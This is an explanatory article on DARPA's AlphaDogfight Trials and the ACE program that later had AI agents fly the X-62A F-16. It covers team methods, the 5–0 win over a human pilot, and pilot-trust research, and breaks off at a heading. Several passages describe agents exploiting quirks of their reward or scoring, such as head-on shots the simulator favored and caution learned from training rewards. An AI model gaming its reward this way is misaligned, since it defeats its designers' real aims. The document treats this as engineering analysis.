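# The DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials and the AI-Flown F-16s That Followed

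## How the contest was set up and run, 2019 to May 2020

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest held in 2019 and 2020 in which eight teams built AI programs to fly a simulated F-16 fighter jet in close-range gun fights. Each program, or agent, read the state of the fight and moved the aircraft's controls without human help. The trials ended on August 20, 2020, when an agent from Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat a US Air Force F-16 pilot 5–0. AI agents have since flown real F-16s.

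### Why DARPA began with dogfights

DARPA meant the contest as a first step toward Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a larger program it launched in May 2019 to increase pilots' trust in combat automation. The program grew out of an idea DARPA calls mosaic warfare. DARPA explained in *Training AI to Win a Dogfight* (2019) that the US military had mainly emphasized highly capable crewed systems, which are expensive and slow to develop. A mosaic force would mix crewed aircraft with much cheaper uncrewed ones, and commanders could recombine the aircraft for different tasks or quickly replace those they lost.

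A pilot who directs several uncrewed aircraft from a cockpit has little attention left for flying, so DARPA wanted software to take over the split-second maneuvering. Colonel Dan Javorsek, a former F-16 pilot who managed both ACE and the trials, described the future pilot in DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) as "a battle manager supervising multiple airborne platforms". The plan would fail if pilots refused to hand over the controls, so the program focused heavily on their trust in the software.

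DARPA expected dogfights to be rare in future wars, but said it started with them because human pilots learn close combat early, as a test of their skill and a way to build trust in them. New fighter pilots learn to take off, navigate and land, and then go straight on to dogfighting. Javorsek told Popular Science, in *Watch a computer clobber a human pilot in a simulated fighter jet*, that other autonomy projects had tended to fixate on combat beyond visual range, "which is not the first thing we do with our pilots".

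Dogfights also suit machine learning. They have a clear objective and a measurable outcome, and physics limits what either aircraft can do. Tim Grayson, who directed the DARPA office in charge, called dogfighting "a closed-world problem that an AI algorithm can learn really well" in Aviation Week's article *DARPA*. He added that battle management was still a long way off for machines. The features that made dogfighting learnable also made it easier than much of what a pilot in a mosaic force would face, so a win would be good evidence about an AI's maneuvering but only indirect evidence about how it would handle the rest.

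The trials came before ACE's main contracts for algorithms because DARPA first wanted to draw more AI developers into the field. In the summer of 2019, a research consortium called the Autonomy Research Collaboration Network called for entries. DARPA (2019) described the trials as related to ACE but not formally part of it. DARPA offered no prize money, and Javorsek called a fight against a human pilot the "grand prize".

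DARPA hired the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) in Laurel, Maryland, to run the contest. APL built the simulator, wrote practice opponents, hosted the events and advised on the choice of teams. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), APL's own account, lists three questions the contest was meant to answer: whether an AI algorithm could learn to fight within visual range; whether the program could capture new ideas by attracting a diverse set of companies, including some from outside the traditional defense industry; and whether an unusual program structure could speed up the development of new AI technology. The last two questions concern how the Pentagon buys technology, which helps explain why DARPA held a tournament instead of waiting for a single delivery at the end of a contract.

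### Dogfighting and machine learning in outline

Fighter pilots train for close combat with basic fighter maneuvers, the standard moves for gaining a firing position or denying one to the opponent. A practice fight can start with the pilot behind the opponent (offensive), with the pilot ahead of the opponent (defensive), or with neither side at an advantage (neutral). In a typical neutral start, the two aircraft fly toward each other and pass, a moment called the merge. Each then turns hard to get behind the other.

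Researchers at the Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI), one of the eight teams, interviewed fighter pilots about what wins dogfights. GTRI (2020) reported that the essentials included getting behind the opponent and staying there. Pilots call the ideal position the control zone. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023), by Lockheed Martin's team, describes it as a rough cone behind the opponent's tail, 20 degrees wide at 2,000 feet and 40 degrees wide at 4,000 feet. From there the pursuer keeps the advantage whatever the opponent does.

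Several teams taught their agents to fight by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the situation, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that may be positive or negative. Over many fights it adjusts its policy, the rule that turns situations into actions, so as to make the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

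Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ is the reward at the next, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count a little less. Nobody labels the correct maneuver for the agent. It has to repeat actions that have brought rewards before and also try new ones, since an untried action may bring a larger reward.

Dogfighting is hard to learn by trial and error because the natural reward, damage to the opponent, almost never arrives at first. An untrained agent moves the controls more or less at random, so it seldom points its aircraft's nose at an opponent from close range. One remedy is reward shaping, in which designers add smaller rewards for progress, such as closing in from behind. DeMay and colleagues warn that an agent may collect these extra rewards in ways nobody intended, and that it may miss a better solution because the designers have written part of the solution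 in advance.

A curriculum of gradually harder tasks is another way around the problem. Hussain, Gaudio and colleagues (2021) give an example from air combat in *The intersection between Machine Learning & Guidance, Navigation, and Controls (GNC)*, a presentation by engineers from Boeing and its subsidiary Aurora Flight Sciences. Training begins with the agent directly behind its opponent, moves through offensive, neutral and defensive starting positions, and ends with the agent starting directly in front.

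Teams could also use self-play, in which an agent trains against current and earlier copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. Self-play requires a very large number of fights, which the trials' simulator could supply because it ran much faster than real time.

### The simulator and its scoring

APL built the simulator largely from open-source software. Its core was JSBSim, a flight model that calculates how an aircraft moves along and rotates about three axes. The trials began with a model of the F-15C fighter and switched to the F-16 at the second event. Pope and colleagues describe the F-16 version, in which every fight followed the same cycle.

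In each cycle, the simulator gave each agent its own position, velocity, acceleration, orientation, fuel, thrust and remaining health, as well as the opponent's position, velocity, orientation and health. All the numbers were exact, whereas a real pilot depends on eyesight and on sensors that make errors. The agent returned settings for four controls: ailerons to roll the aircraft, elevator to pitch the nose up or down, rudder to swing it left or right, and throttle. JSBSim then calculated the resulting motion, and the cycle repeated. An agent could send up to 50 sets of settings per simulated second.

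A fight lasted at most 300 seconds, long enough for 15,000 such cycles. An agent won when its opponent's health reached zero, either from gun damage or from dropping below 1,000 feet, a minimum altitude that pilots call the hard deck. If both aircraft survived to the time limit, the fight was a draw.

The gun itself was an abstraction, with no trigger for the agent to pull. Each aircraft instead projected an invisible cone from its nose, the weapons engagement zone, and an opponent lost health for as long as it stayed inside. The cone had an aperture of 2 degrees and counted only between 500 and 3,000 feet, which makes it about 17 feet across at the near end and 105 feet at the far end. (Aviation Week put the cone at 1 degree, probably measuring from the center line.) Inside the zone, the damage per second at a distance of d feet was

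(3000 − d) / 2500

and everywhere else it was zero. At 1,000 feet the formula gives 2000/2500, or 0.8. At 2,500 feet it gives 500/2500, or 0.2, so the closer shot does four times the damage. The rate peaks at 1.0 at 500 feet, and any closer than that the damage stops altogether.

The formula had no term for direction, so a head-on hit counted as much as a hit from behind, and two aircraft pointing at each other could both lose health. The simulator also did not keep aircraft apart. In US training exercises, pilots normally may not come within 500 feet of each other or face off directly, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020). The distance prevents accidents and reflects a danger of real combat, where a pilot who destroys a target at very close range may fly into the wreckage. Wreckage did not matter in the simulator because a fight ended as soon as one side's health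 ran out. The scoring therefore favored close shots from any angle, although pilots are trained to prefer the slower work of getting behind the opponent.

### Practice opponents and the Coliseum

Before the first event, Johns Hopkins APL built practice opponents of different skill levels for the teams. APL said the different levels were meant to let the agents train much as pilots do.

| Opponent | Behavior | What it simulated |
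|---|---|---|
| Zombie | Flew straight and level at a fixed speed | A cruise missile |
| Rosie | Made small, timed changes of altitude and speed | A basic turning pattern (one-circle flow) |
| BUD FSM | Recognized the state of the fight and chose a scripted response | A novice pilot |
| AlphaMav0 | Fought with tactics learned in self-play, without human input | An expert pilot |

The agents on the lower rungs followed hand-written rules, some of them crude. Under one rule, APL's basic agents flew at maximum speed straight toward any target more than 10 miles away and less than 60 degrees off the nose. BUD FSM was a finite-state machine, a program that moves between a fixed set of states according to rules. If an agent of this type detected an opponent closing from behind, it could slow down sharply and force the pursuer to overshoot.

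AlphaMav0 came from the Coliseum, a training system that grew out of an APL research project begun in 2018. The Coliseum stored an agent's earlier versions, had the newest version fight them, and checked its win ratio at intervals. When the ratio reached a target, the Coliseum added a frozen copy to the store and started on the next version. It picked stronger opponents more often but kept some variety, so that the agent did not learn tricks that worked against only one rival. It estimated strength with Elo ratings, which chess players also use and which need many games to become accurate. Each success also moved the curriculum one step closer to the full dogfight. DeMay and colleagues argue that a well-designed curriculum can remove the need for reward shaping.

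### The eight teams

DARPA selected the teams in August 2019 and announced them in October. They were Aurora Flight Sciences, EpiSci, GTRI, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech. The smallest team had four people. Heron had 30 employees, according to *AI Claims "Flawless Victory" Going Undefeated In Digital Dogfight* (Trevithick, 2020), and Lockheed Martin was one of the world's largest defense contractors.

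Their methods ranged from hand-written rules to pure learning, with hybrids in between. Aurora tried most of that range. Its engineers began with proportional navigation, a guidance rule for steering onto an intercept course, and then wrote an expert system from rules and objectives that pilots had designed. They next built an end-to-end agent, which turned flight data directly into control inputs. It learned first by imitation and then by reinforcement against the two earlier designs. Self-play produced new tactics. The team settled on a hierarchy in which a master policy chose among specialized ones, partly because its behavior was easier to understand. Hussain and colleagues concluded that performance and interpretability are hard to balance.

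GTRI interviewed pilots, expressed what they said in mathematical terms, and rewarded its agent for the right behavior. The agent also picked up behaviors the researchers had not taught it. Lockheed Martin also used a learned hierarchy, with pilots' advice built into the rewards. Heron relied on reinforcement learning against a large league of varied agents. Lockheed Martin's and Heron's approaches were both toward the learning end of the range.

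EpiSci may have used a hybrid approach. The Batch reported that a later EpiSci agent combined deep learning, reinforcement learning and rules, and that the company had honed its technology in the trials. DeMay and colleagues describe PhysicsAI's approach to training only as novel. The methods of Perspecta Labs and SoarTech are less well documented.

### From Trial 1 to the May 2020 scrimmage

The program formally began on September 30, 2019, seven weeks before Trial 1 opened at APL on November 19. (DARPA's closing release put Trial 1 in October, but APL's timeline and DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Final Event Moved to August* (2020) agree on the November date.) Trial 1 was an exhibition. The Federal Laboratory Consortium's *DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials Competition, Final Round* (2020) describes it as a chance for teams to face APL's agents and test the simulator at scale.

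Javorsek told Popular Science that many agents flew into the ground and others ignored the opponent and headed off in some direction. Heron's lead developer, Benjamin Bell, told Aviation Week that the company's agents were "not very good at flying" a week before the event.

Trial 2 followed at APL on January 28–30, 2020, and the organizers ranked the teams for the first time. APL supplied a more capable opponent, and the F-16 replaced the F-15, partly to show that the teams' methods could carry over to another aircraft. The agents now chased and evaded. Javorsek said pilots thought their flying looked a lot like basic fighter maneuvers, and DeMay and colleagues say the same of the leading teams' flying four months after the start. Both assessments come from people who ran the program, and the scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones because the aircraft and opponent had changed.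 Still, the agents had improved against harder opposition, though they remained obviously weak at low altitude. Bell said that in the earlier trials, Heron's agents broke the hard deck in almost half of defensive situations.

DARPA first planned the final for March 2020 near Las Vegas and later set it for April. The COVID-19 pandemic delayed it until August, and the teams used the extra months to refine their agents. To fill the gap, APL added a virtual scrimmage, Trial 2.5, on May 18, 2020. Teams sent their agents to APL, which matched them in a round robin.

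In both earlier trials, the teams had fought APL's agents, which they could study and practice against at leisure. A rival's agent might do something that none of APL's did, so an entry tuned to beat the ladder could now lose. DeMay and colleagues report no scores from the day. Lockheed Martin, at least, prepared for its rivals by training its agent against itself and thirty other opponents, some of which the team designed to mimic other competitors' entries. Another virtual scrimmage followed in July, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Go Virtual for Final Event* (2020), and in August the teams fought one another in public for the first time.

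## The August 2020 final and why the AI won

The final ran from August 18 to 20, 2020, and Johns Hopkins APL broadcast it online from Maryland. On the first day, the eight agents fought five of APL's own agents. On the second, they fought one another in a round robin, with 20 fights per pairing and starting positions that ranged from offensive to defensive. Heron, Lockheed Martin, PhysicsAI and Aurora had the best scores, in that order, and advanced to a knockout round on the third day.

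Each knockout match had 20 fights from neutral starts. DeMay and colleagues give the scores in kills, so they do not always add up to 20. Lockheed Martin beat PhysicsAI 13–2, and Heron beat Aurora 17–2 and then Lockheed Martin 16–4. Heron's agent scored 213 kills against other agents and lost its own aircraft 16 times, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

The AI's last opponent was a human pilot, whom DARPA identified only by his call sign, Banger, for security reasons. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*, Banger flew for the District of Columbia Air National Guard, had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had recently graduated from the Air Force's elite F-16 Weapons Instructor Course. For the match he wore a virtual-reality headset and flew with a joystick.

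The first four fights were short. The two aircraft flew toward each other, and Heron's agent did most of its damage at the merge. "Standard things we do as fighter pilots are not working," Banger said between rounds, as Pressman reported in *An F-16 pilot took on A.I. in a dogfight. Here's who won* (2020). In the fifth fight he stopped meeting the agent nose to nose. He turned sharply out of the plane in which the two aircraft were maneuvering and survived the early merges. The fight became a long turning contest at up to nine times the force of gravity (9 G), until the agent got behind him and won. Colin Price, a Navy squadron commander who analyzed the match for The War Zone, counted 15 valid gun uses by the agent over the five fights and none by Banger.

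### How Heron built its agent

Heron's agent, Falco, used a neural network that learned the whole job by reinforcement learning, from moving the controls to choosing tactics. In *Heron Systems turns focus to small UAVs after DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials win*, Host reports that Brett Darcey, a Heron vice president, attributed the win to this approach and said Heron's rivals had used expert systems or hybrid hierarchies.

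Darcey gave a fuller account in Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020). Heron first taught its agents to handle the aircraft expertly, then to recognize openings, reasoning that a pilot needs flying skill to act on a good idea. The reward was simple and depended mainly on the distance between the two aircraft and the track angle, which is the angle between the aircraft's nose and the opponent.

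Heron began with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that rewards an agent for varying its actions as well as for scoring. Progress stalled, and in February or March 2020 the company switched to proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each training update can change the policy. Darcey said the old algorithm had been holding the agent back. That may be right, but PPO cannot fully explain the win, because Aurora lost 17–2 even though, according to Hussain and colleagues, its basic agent also used PPO.

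The choice of training opponents probably mattered as much. Heron ran a league modeled on the one behind AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. The agents in Heron's league had different rewards and network designs, so they flew differently. Heron's Benjamin Bell said in an online question session that the final agent had trained against 102 of them, Tech Monitor reported. Bell said this variety had made it robust enough to beat any opponent, including the human pilot.

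The league also produced the head-on attack that won most of the fights, which nobody at Heron had programmed. According to Darcey, the agents became so good at basic fighter maneuvers that they could no longer get behind one another, and their fights ended in draws. Agents that fired during the first pass instead were able to win, so they rose to the top of the league, and Heron kept them.

Hitting an opponent in that pass requires steady aim, since the gun counted only inside a cone 2 degrees wide. Bell thought Heron's control scheme gave it an edge here. Falco adjusted its controls about 10 times a second, while most rivals seemed to use the full 50, he said in remarks that Aviation Today quoted. The slower rate made the flying smoother. It also forced the agent to plan a path that would keep the opponent in the cone for the next few seconds, because it had fewer chances to correct itself.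 This is an engineer's judgment after a win, and neither Bell nor Darcey described an experiment that changed only the control rate. Lockheed Martin, by contrast, raised its rate from 10 adjustments a second to 50 during the contest.

Timing may have helped too. Darcey said Heron was far ahead in April 2020 and that the other semifinalists caught up during the pandemic delay. Heron pulled away again only near the end. Darcey was not sure Heron would have won in June or July.

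Darcey told Overt Defense that he thought the 4 billion dogfights credited to the agent in some press coverage were steps of 100 milliseconds. The coverage equated the total with about 12 years of experience, or about a tenth of a second per dogfight, which matches the length of a step and is too short for a fight. DIGIT gave a similar figure of "over 4 billion simulations". Darcey also said that the submitted agent had 31 years of flight training, or nearly 10 billion steps at the same rate. The larger total may include training inherited from earlier versions, but Darcey did not explain the difference.

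### Lockheed Martin's agent, PHANG-MAN

The runner-up is the best documented of the eight agents. Pope and colleagues describe PHANG-MAN as a hierarchy with three separately trained policies at the bottom and a selector on top. Each of the three could fly a whole fight alone, but each had its own style:

| Policy | What its rewards encouraged |
|---|---|
| Control zone | Getting behind the opponent and staying there |
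| Aggressive shooter | Firing from any direction, above all at shorter range, where hits do more damage |
| Conservative shooter | Holding any firing position, even for small amounts of damage, and avoiding all enemy fire |

The selector chose which policy to put in charge 10 times a second, based on the state of the fight, and the chosen policy set the controls 50 times a second. Lockheed Martin trained the three policies first, for up to a month each, then froze them and trained the selector for up to a week. Freezing the policies meant that the selector did not have to adapt to changes in them as it learned.

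All four networks learned by soft actor-critic, the method Heron had abandoned. It looks for the policy that makes the expected sum of

rₜ + αH

over all steps as large as possible. Here rₜ is the reward at step t, H is the entropy of the policy, which measures how varied its actions are, and α sets how much variety is worth. An agent trained this way goes on trying alternatives where rewards are low and settles down where they are high.

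One term in both shooters' rewards penalized the track angle θ, in degrees, by

−(θ / 180)^(4/9)

Because the exponent is small, the reward increases fastest over the last few degrees. Turning from 180 degrees to 170 improves it by about 0.025, while turning from 10 degrees to 0 improves it by about 0.28. The formula ignores which way the opponent is facing, so the shooters learned to attack from every side, including head-on. The control-zone policy used a different term that gave the highest reward for pointing at the opponent from directly behind.

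Lockheed Martin tested 13 versions of the hierarchy in 300 fights each against three sparring partners. The first version finished with 52 more wins than losses, and the version it submitted finished with 134 more. In one later version, the selector learned from gun rewards alone, without the terms for track angle and low altitude, and its margin was 91. Two versions with those terms and the same three policies had margins of 119 and 126. This suggests that the extra terms helped, though the comparison is rough because the starting positions also differed a little.

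### How the rewards cost Lockheed Martin the final

Pope and colleagues report that PHANG-MAN scored 7% more shots than Heron's agent in the final. It lost because its shots came from farther away and did less damage. Inside 800 feet, it tended to break off and position itself for the next pass, while Heron's agent kept attacking. Most fights ended in the first exchange, with Heron's aircraft nearly destroyed.

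The paper traces this to two choices in training. Under contest conditions, fights often ended within moments of the first hit, so the agent gained little experience of exchanging fire. To give it more, Lockheed Martin multiplied both aircraft's health by ten. A hit that would take half of an opponent's health in the contest took a twentieth in training, so there was always time for another pass. The team also left the opponent's health out of the agent's inputs and rewards, although the simulator supplied the number. PHANG-MAN therefore could not distinguish an undamaged opponent from one that another burst would destroy. Pope and colleagues write that they "inadvertently trained our agent to allow giving away near victories".

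The published reward formulas point to a third likely cause, which the paper does not discuss. All three policies and the selector earned rewards for hitting the opponent, but at distances d below 1,950 feet the formula multiplied those rewards by

1 / (1 + e^(−(d − 1000) / 50))

This factor is 0.98 at 1,200 feet, 0.5 at 1,000 feet and only 0.02 at 800 feet. The penalty for taking fire stayed close to full strength down to 500 feet, so at 800 feet the agent could earn almost no reward for shooting but still risked a large penalty by staying. The contest's own scoring, by contrast, awarded more damage at closer range, with 0.88 per second at 800 feet and 0.72 at 1,200.

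Each of these choices had a sensible purpose, and the agent learned to do what the rewards encouraged, but that was slightly different from winning. The side effect was excessive caution, rather than the exploitation of a loophole that DeMay and colleagues' warning about reward shaping usually brings to mind.

Heron's simpler reward also led to behavior that nobody had asked for, which suited the scoring but might not suit an air force. In Sandboxx News' *AI WINS FLAWLESS VICTORY AGAINST HUMAN FIGHTER PILOT IN DARPA DOGFIGHT*, Bell said that the agent weighed damage to the opponent and risk to itself equally, and would enter a neutral merge on a 51% chance of a kill. If every failure meant losing the aircraft, a jet that kept accepting those odds would have about a 3% chance of surviving five merges. Bell said Heron could make the agent more careful. Pope and colleagues argue that PHANG-MAN's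 habits would make it the better wingman where self-preservation matters, which is reasonable, though PHANG-MAN was their own agent and lost to Heron's.

The two companies also disagree about which agent had the advantage when both survived the first pass. Darcey said Falco could then outmaneuver Lockheed Martin's agent, PHANG-MAN, and get behind it. Pope and colleagues say PHANG-MAN could generally gain and keep the advantage whenever it survived the first exchange. Too few fights lasted that long for the score to settle the question.

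PHANG-MAN also beat a graduate of the F-16 Weapons Instructor Course 5–0, which most coverage left out. It took shots from head-on and from the side and exploited the pilot's mistakes. The paper does not say whether the pilot was Banger. Either way, PHANG-MAN had a different design and a more cautious style than Heron's agent, so the human defeat did not depend on Heron's particular tactics.

### Objections to the result

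The most serious objection is that the agents worked from exact data, while Banger had to watch for the opponent through a headset. Major Justin Lee, an F-35 instructor, told Sandboxx News that the hardest part of a dogfight is perceiving what the adversary is doing. The agents did not have to do this. APL tried to narrow the gap by enlarging the enemy aircraft in the headset, marking its direction when it was out of view and displaying its distance. Darcey conceded to Overt Defense that the agent had a great advantage, but said the aim was only to show that the technology deserved to be taken seriously. Heron's developers pointed out that a real agent could take data from radar and other sensors instead of analyzing camera images. That plan is plausible, but the trials did not test how the agents would cope with sensor errors.

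Critics also noted that the fights allowed only guns, which Verdict likened to the Second World War. Price replied in The War Zone that pilots regard a guns-only fight as the true test of maneuvering. He also said that aiming a missile is not so different, and that an AI given the same data could probably take a valid shot faster than he could. His answer addresses the lack of missiles better than it addresses the unrealistic gun. A real pilot has to aim ahead of a moving target because bullets take time to arrive. The simulated gun worked more like a laser beam, so the agents only had to point directly at the opponent.

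Heron's agent also made head-on attacks, which US training rules forbid. It sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision, a fifth of the minimum distance the rules allow. Price estimated that a head-on merge leaves about three seconds to track, judge and shoot while also avoiding the other aircraft. Pilots never practice these attacks, so Banger hadn't trained to use or counter them. Bell replied that a tactic can frighten pilots and still work, and that training rules do not bind an enemy. The agent also stayed within the F-16's G limits. But the simulator didn't penalize flying through wreckage, so the trials can't show whether the attack would be worth the risk in a real aircraft. The fifth fight is better evidence of flying skill, because the agent won it from behind.

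Banger fought in a virtual-reality cockpit. GTRI observed that fighter pilots do not usually train in virtual reality and that the outcome might have been different in a familiar setting. But the simulation also helped Banger by sparing him the physical strain of the 9 G turns in the last fight. Price once held 9 G for about 30 seconds in a centrifuge, then went home and took a nap. In a real jet, the long turning fight would have worn Banger down without affecting the agent.

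Five fights against one person is a small sample. If the two sides had been evenly matched, the agent would have had a 1-in-32 chance of winning all five, and the 15–0 count of gun shots makes luck even less likely. Banger could also adapt between fights, while the rules barred the agent from learning. He lasted longer each time but never won. The fights are much weaker evidence about pilots in general. During the broadcast, DARPA said it would take the AI to Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada so other pilots could fly against it.

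Javorsek said the agent might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact", meaning a quirk of the simulator that no real aircraft shares. Testing it against more pilots would not settle that doubt. Nobody has shown that Heron's agent did this, but Lockheed Martin found that its own network gave outputs that differed by about a millionth on different graphics chips. At 50 control inputs a second, these differences sometimes grew enough to turn a win into a loss. The team fixed the problem by cutting off the extra decimal places.

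### The headlines and DARPA's own claims

The Next Web reported the result under the headline *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020), The Decoder ran *Dogfight AI destroys Air Force pilots in VR test flight*, and Trevithick's article in The War Zone announced a "Flawless Victory". The headlines left little room for doubt, but all three articles went on to say that real flight might turn out differently. Verdict compared the win to Deep Blue's over Garry Kasparov at chess and AlphaGo's over Lee Sedol at Go. The comparison fits the machine's dominance, but Heron's agent won in a simulation of air combat, while a chess computer plays the real game.

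Javorsek was more careful. In the statement that DARPA released six days later, he praised the agent for consistently beating a human pilot "in this limited environment". He had told Pressman that the result came with "plenty of caveats and disclaimers" and that pilots never trust simulation alone. But David Honey, DARPA's acting deputy director, had said in his opening speech, before the final's first fight, that the tools were ready for weapons designers to use.

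Javorsek estimated that even a finished system would take about ten years to reach a combat jet such as the F-15 or F-16. He told reporters he would consider the event a success if it convinced even a couple of pilots. Price, for one, said afterward that he was "certainly ready to invite AI into the cockpit".

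## From simulation to a real F-16, 2021 to 2024

In September 2020, about three weeks after the final, US Defense Secretary Mark Esper predicted that the simulated fights would lead to a contest between full-scale tactical aircraft in 2024. According to DeMay and colleagues, DARPA planned for ACE agents to fly first in simulation, then control small drones, and finally fly full-size aircraft such as the F-16.

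### Harder simulations and a skipped phase

In February 2021, APL hosted ACE's first contest since the AlphaDogfight Trials. Two friendly F-16s now fought a single enemy, and they had a simulated missile for longer shots as well as the gun. In The War Zone's *AI-Controlled F-16s Are Now Working As A Team In DARPA's Virtual Dogfights*, Javorsek said the new fights let DARPA check whether agents obeyed the firing restrictions that keep pilots from hitting their own side. The trials had not tested this because the only other aircraft was always an enemy.

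Johns Hopkins APL announced in a press release that small drones would fight live later in 2021, and that an AI would fly the L-39, a full-size jet trainer, against real opponents in late 2023 and 2024. Janes reported that Calspan, a flight-research company, would modify up to four L-39s and test them over Lake Ontario.

Javorsek called the move to real aircraft "a critical test for most AI algorithms". He said earlier projects had proved brittle at this point because some of their software relied too heavily on quirks of the simulator. After the final, he had suggested that Heron's agent might have the same problem.

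DARPA skipped the drone phase and went straight to the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16, although APL tested algorithms on its own small aircraft. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who had taken over ACE from Javorsek, said in DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) that this saved a year or more. The X-62A also carried pilots who could take over if an agent failed.

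By then ACE involved many organizations:

| Organization | Work in ACE |
|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins APL | Built simulations and its own agents, and wrote the software that connects every team's agent to the X-62A |
| EpiSci, PhysicsAI and Shield AI | Built agents that flew on the X-62A in December 2022 |
| Department of the Air Force–MIT AI Accelerator | Trained a newer type of neural network, called a liquid time-constant network, to fly live |
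| University of Iowa Operator Performance Laboratory | Measured pilots' trust in flight |
| Calspan | Worked on the L-39 trainers |
| Air Force Test Pilot School | Ran the X-62A flight tests at Edwards Air Force Base, California |
| Air Force Research Laboratory | Helped pay for the X-62A's modification and tested agents of its own on it |

EpiSci and PhysicsAI had competed in the AlphaDogfight Trials. Shield AI had bought Heron in 2021. The Aviationist's *Artificial Intelligence Successfully Piloted The X-62 VISTA* (2023) noted that DARPA did not name Heron's agent among those that flew in December 2022. Shield AI's agent may have descended from Heron's, but Heron's 5–0 win can't simply be credited to the software that later flew the jet.

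### How ACE measured trust

According to DARPA's *ACE*, the program would measure, calibrate, increase and predict human trust in combat autonomy. Calibration matters because more trust is an improvement only if the agent's performance warrants it.

Glenn Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, a presentation for the AlphaDogfight competitor SoarTech, separates a pilot's trust from the system's trustworthiness. Taylor borrows a test from the researchers Okamura and Yamada that compares three probabilities. P(auto) is the chance that the agent will succeed at a task, P(man) is the chance that the pilot would succeed without it, and P(trust) is the pilot's own estimate of P(auto). A pilot trusts the agent too much when

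P(trust) > P(man) > P(auto)

and too little when

P(trust) < P(man) < P(auto)

Suppose a pilot would win 60% of a certain kind of fight and the agent only 40%. If the pilot believes the agent would win 80%, the pilot will leave it in control even though taking over would be wiser. If the agent would instead win 90% but the pilot believes it would win only 50%, the pilot will take over and do worse. Sensors on a pilot can help estimate P(trust), but P(auto) has to be estimated from the agent's record.

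ACE's first trust flights took place in early 2021 in the University of Iowa's L-29s, two-seat jet trainers. A test pilot sat in the back while sensors recorded the pilot's physical responses. A safety pilot in the front carried out the AI's decisions by hand, so that to the test pilot it was as if the AI were flying. This made the experiment possible before any agent was fit to fly a jet, but it measured reactions to an AI with a human safeguard.

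*Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of nine pilots in nine live-flight scenarios. Each pilot worked on a mission-management task while monitoring an autonomous agent that handled the dogfight. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes, mental workload and task performance. They found three possible signs of trust: whether pilots switched the autonomy off, how much they looked up to check on it, and their mental workload. They validated these signs against conventional self-ratings of trust.

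A pilot who keeps checking on the agent probably trusts it less, but that lower trust may be justified. Highland and colleagues measured trust but left classifying it as appropriate trust, overtrust or undertrust to future work. Their study shows that researchers can collect signs of trust during a live fight, but it does not establish how much pilots should have trusted the agents.

SoarTech worked on the next step, correcting a pilot's trust during a fight. Its virtual-reality cockpit showed the autonomy's assessment of its own position as offensive, neutral or defensive. It also forecast the chance of winning, such as 75% in the next 30 seconds, and warned of upcoming hard turns. Pilots found the position indicator useful, though some wanted it only when the aircraft was on the defensive. The win forecast was difficult to compute, and Taylor said it had to be reliable to be useful. Taylor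 also pointed out that a well-calibrated display must sometimes lower the pilot's trust in the system.

*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) describes a later experiment, partly funded by ACE, in which pilots did combat tasks during live maneuvers with and without a system for directing their attention. With the system, pilots did better at their tasks, reported more trust and had a lower mental workload. As in 2021, the agents' control of the aircraft was only simulated, so the extra trust did not reflect any improvement in an agent's flying.

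DARPA said it held a larger simulator trust event in January 2023 and planned follow-on trust flights in the X-62A for later that year. It has not published results from either. The published experiments therefore support claims about how to measure and influence trust, but not the claim that ACE matched pilots' trust to the agents' real abilities.

### How software flies the X-62A

The X-62A has flown since the 1990s, originally as an aircraft that engineers could program to handle like other types. An F-16 suits this because its pilot already moves the control surfaces through a computer. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Gregory Search, 2025) explains that the F-16's airframe is unstable by design and needs constant computer correction. The pilot's stick movements are in effect requests to that computer. ACE's agents made the same kinds of request,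 through stick, rudder and throttle, and the flight control system worked out how to move the surfaces.

An upgrade called the System for Autonomous Control of Simulation prepared the aircraft for such software. Johns Hopkins APL supplied the ACE Distributed Operations Manager, a framework that linked the jet to the agents. APL said it also developed the simulated weapons, put training rules and safety protocols into the software, and set up the communication links that kept the pilots and ground team informed.

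The safety pilots could disconnect the agent independently of the AI software. According to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), aviation had historically prohibited machine learning in flight-critical systems because of the high risk and the lack of such independent control. Because the pilots could shut the agent off separately, the Air Force did not have to prove in advance that an agent would always behave correctly.

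An Air Force Research Laboratory official said in Edwards AFB's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* that the aircraft's safety trip system let the team update an agent with flight data and fly it again within hours. By 2023, engineers could load new software while the jet waited to take off, and the crew could switch between versions of an agent in the air.

In the X-62A, the agents kept their greatest advantage from the trials, which was exact information. Search reports that the opponent sent them its state, so they did not have to work it out from sensors. That state might consist of fewer than 100 numbers, while an operational aircraft's sensors could produce megabits of data every second, with false alarms and gaps. An enemy would not transmit its position. The flights could therefore show whether an agent could control a real fighter in a fight, but not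 whether it could find and follow an uncooperative opponent.

### The first flights, December 2022

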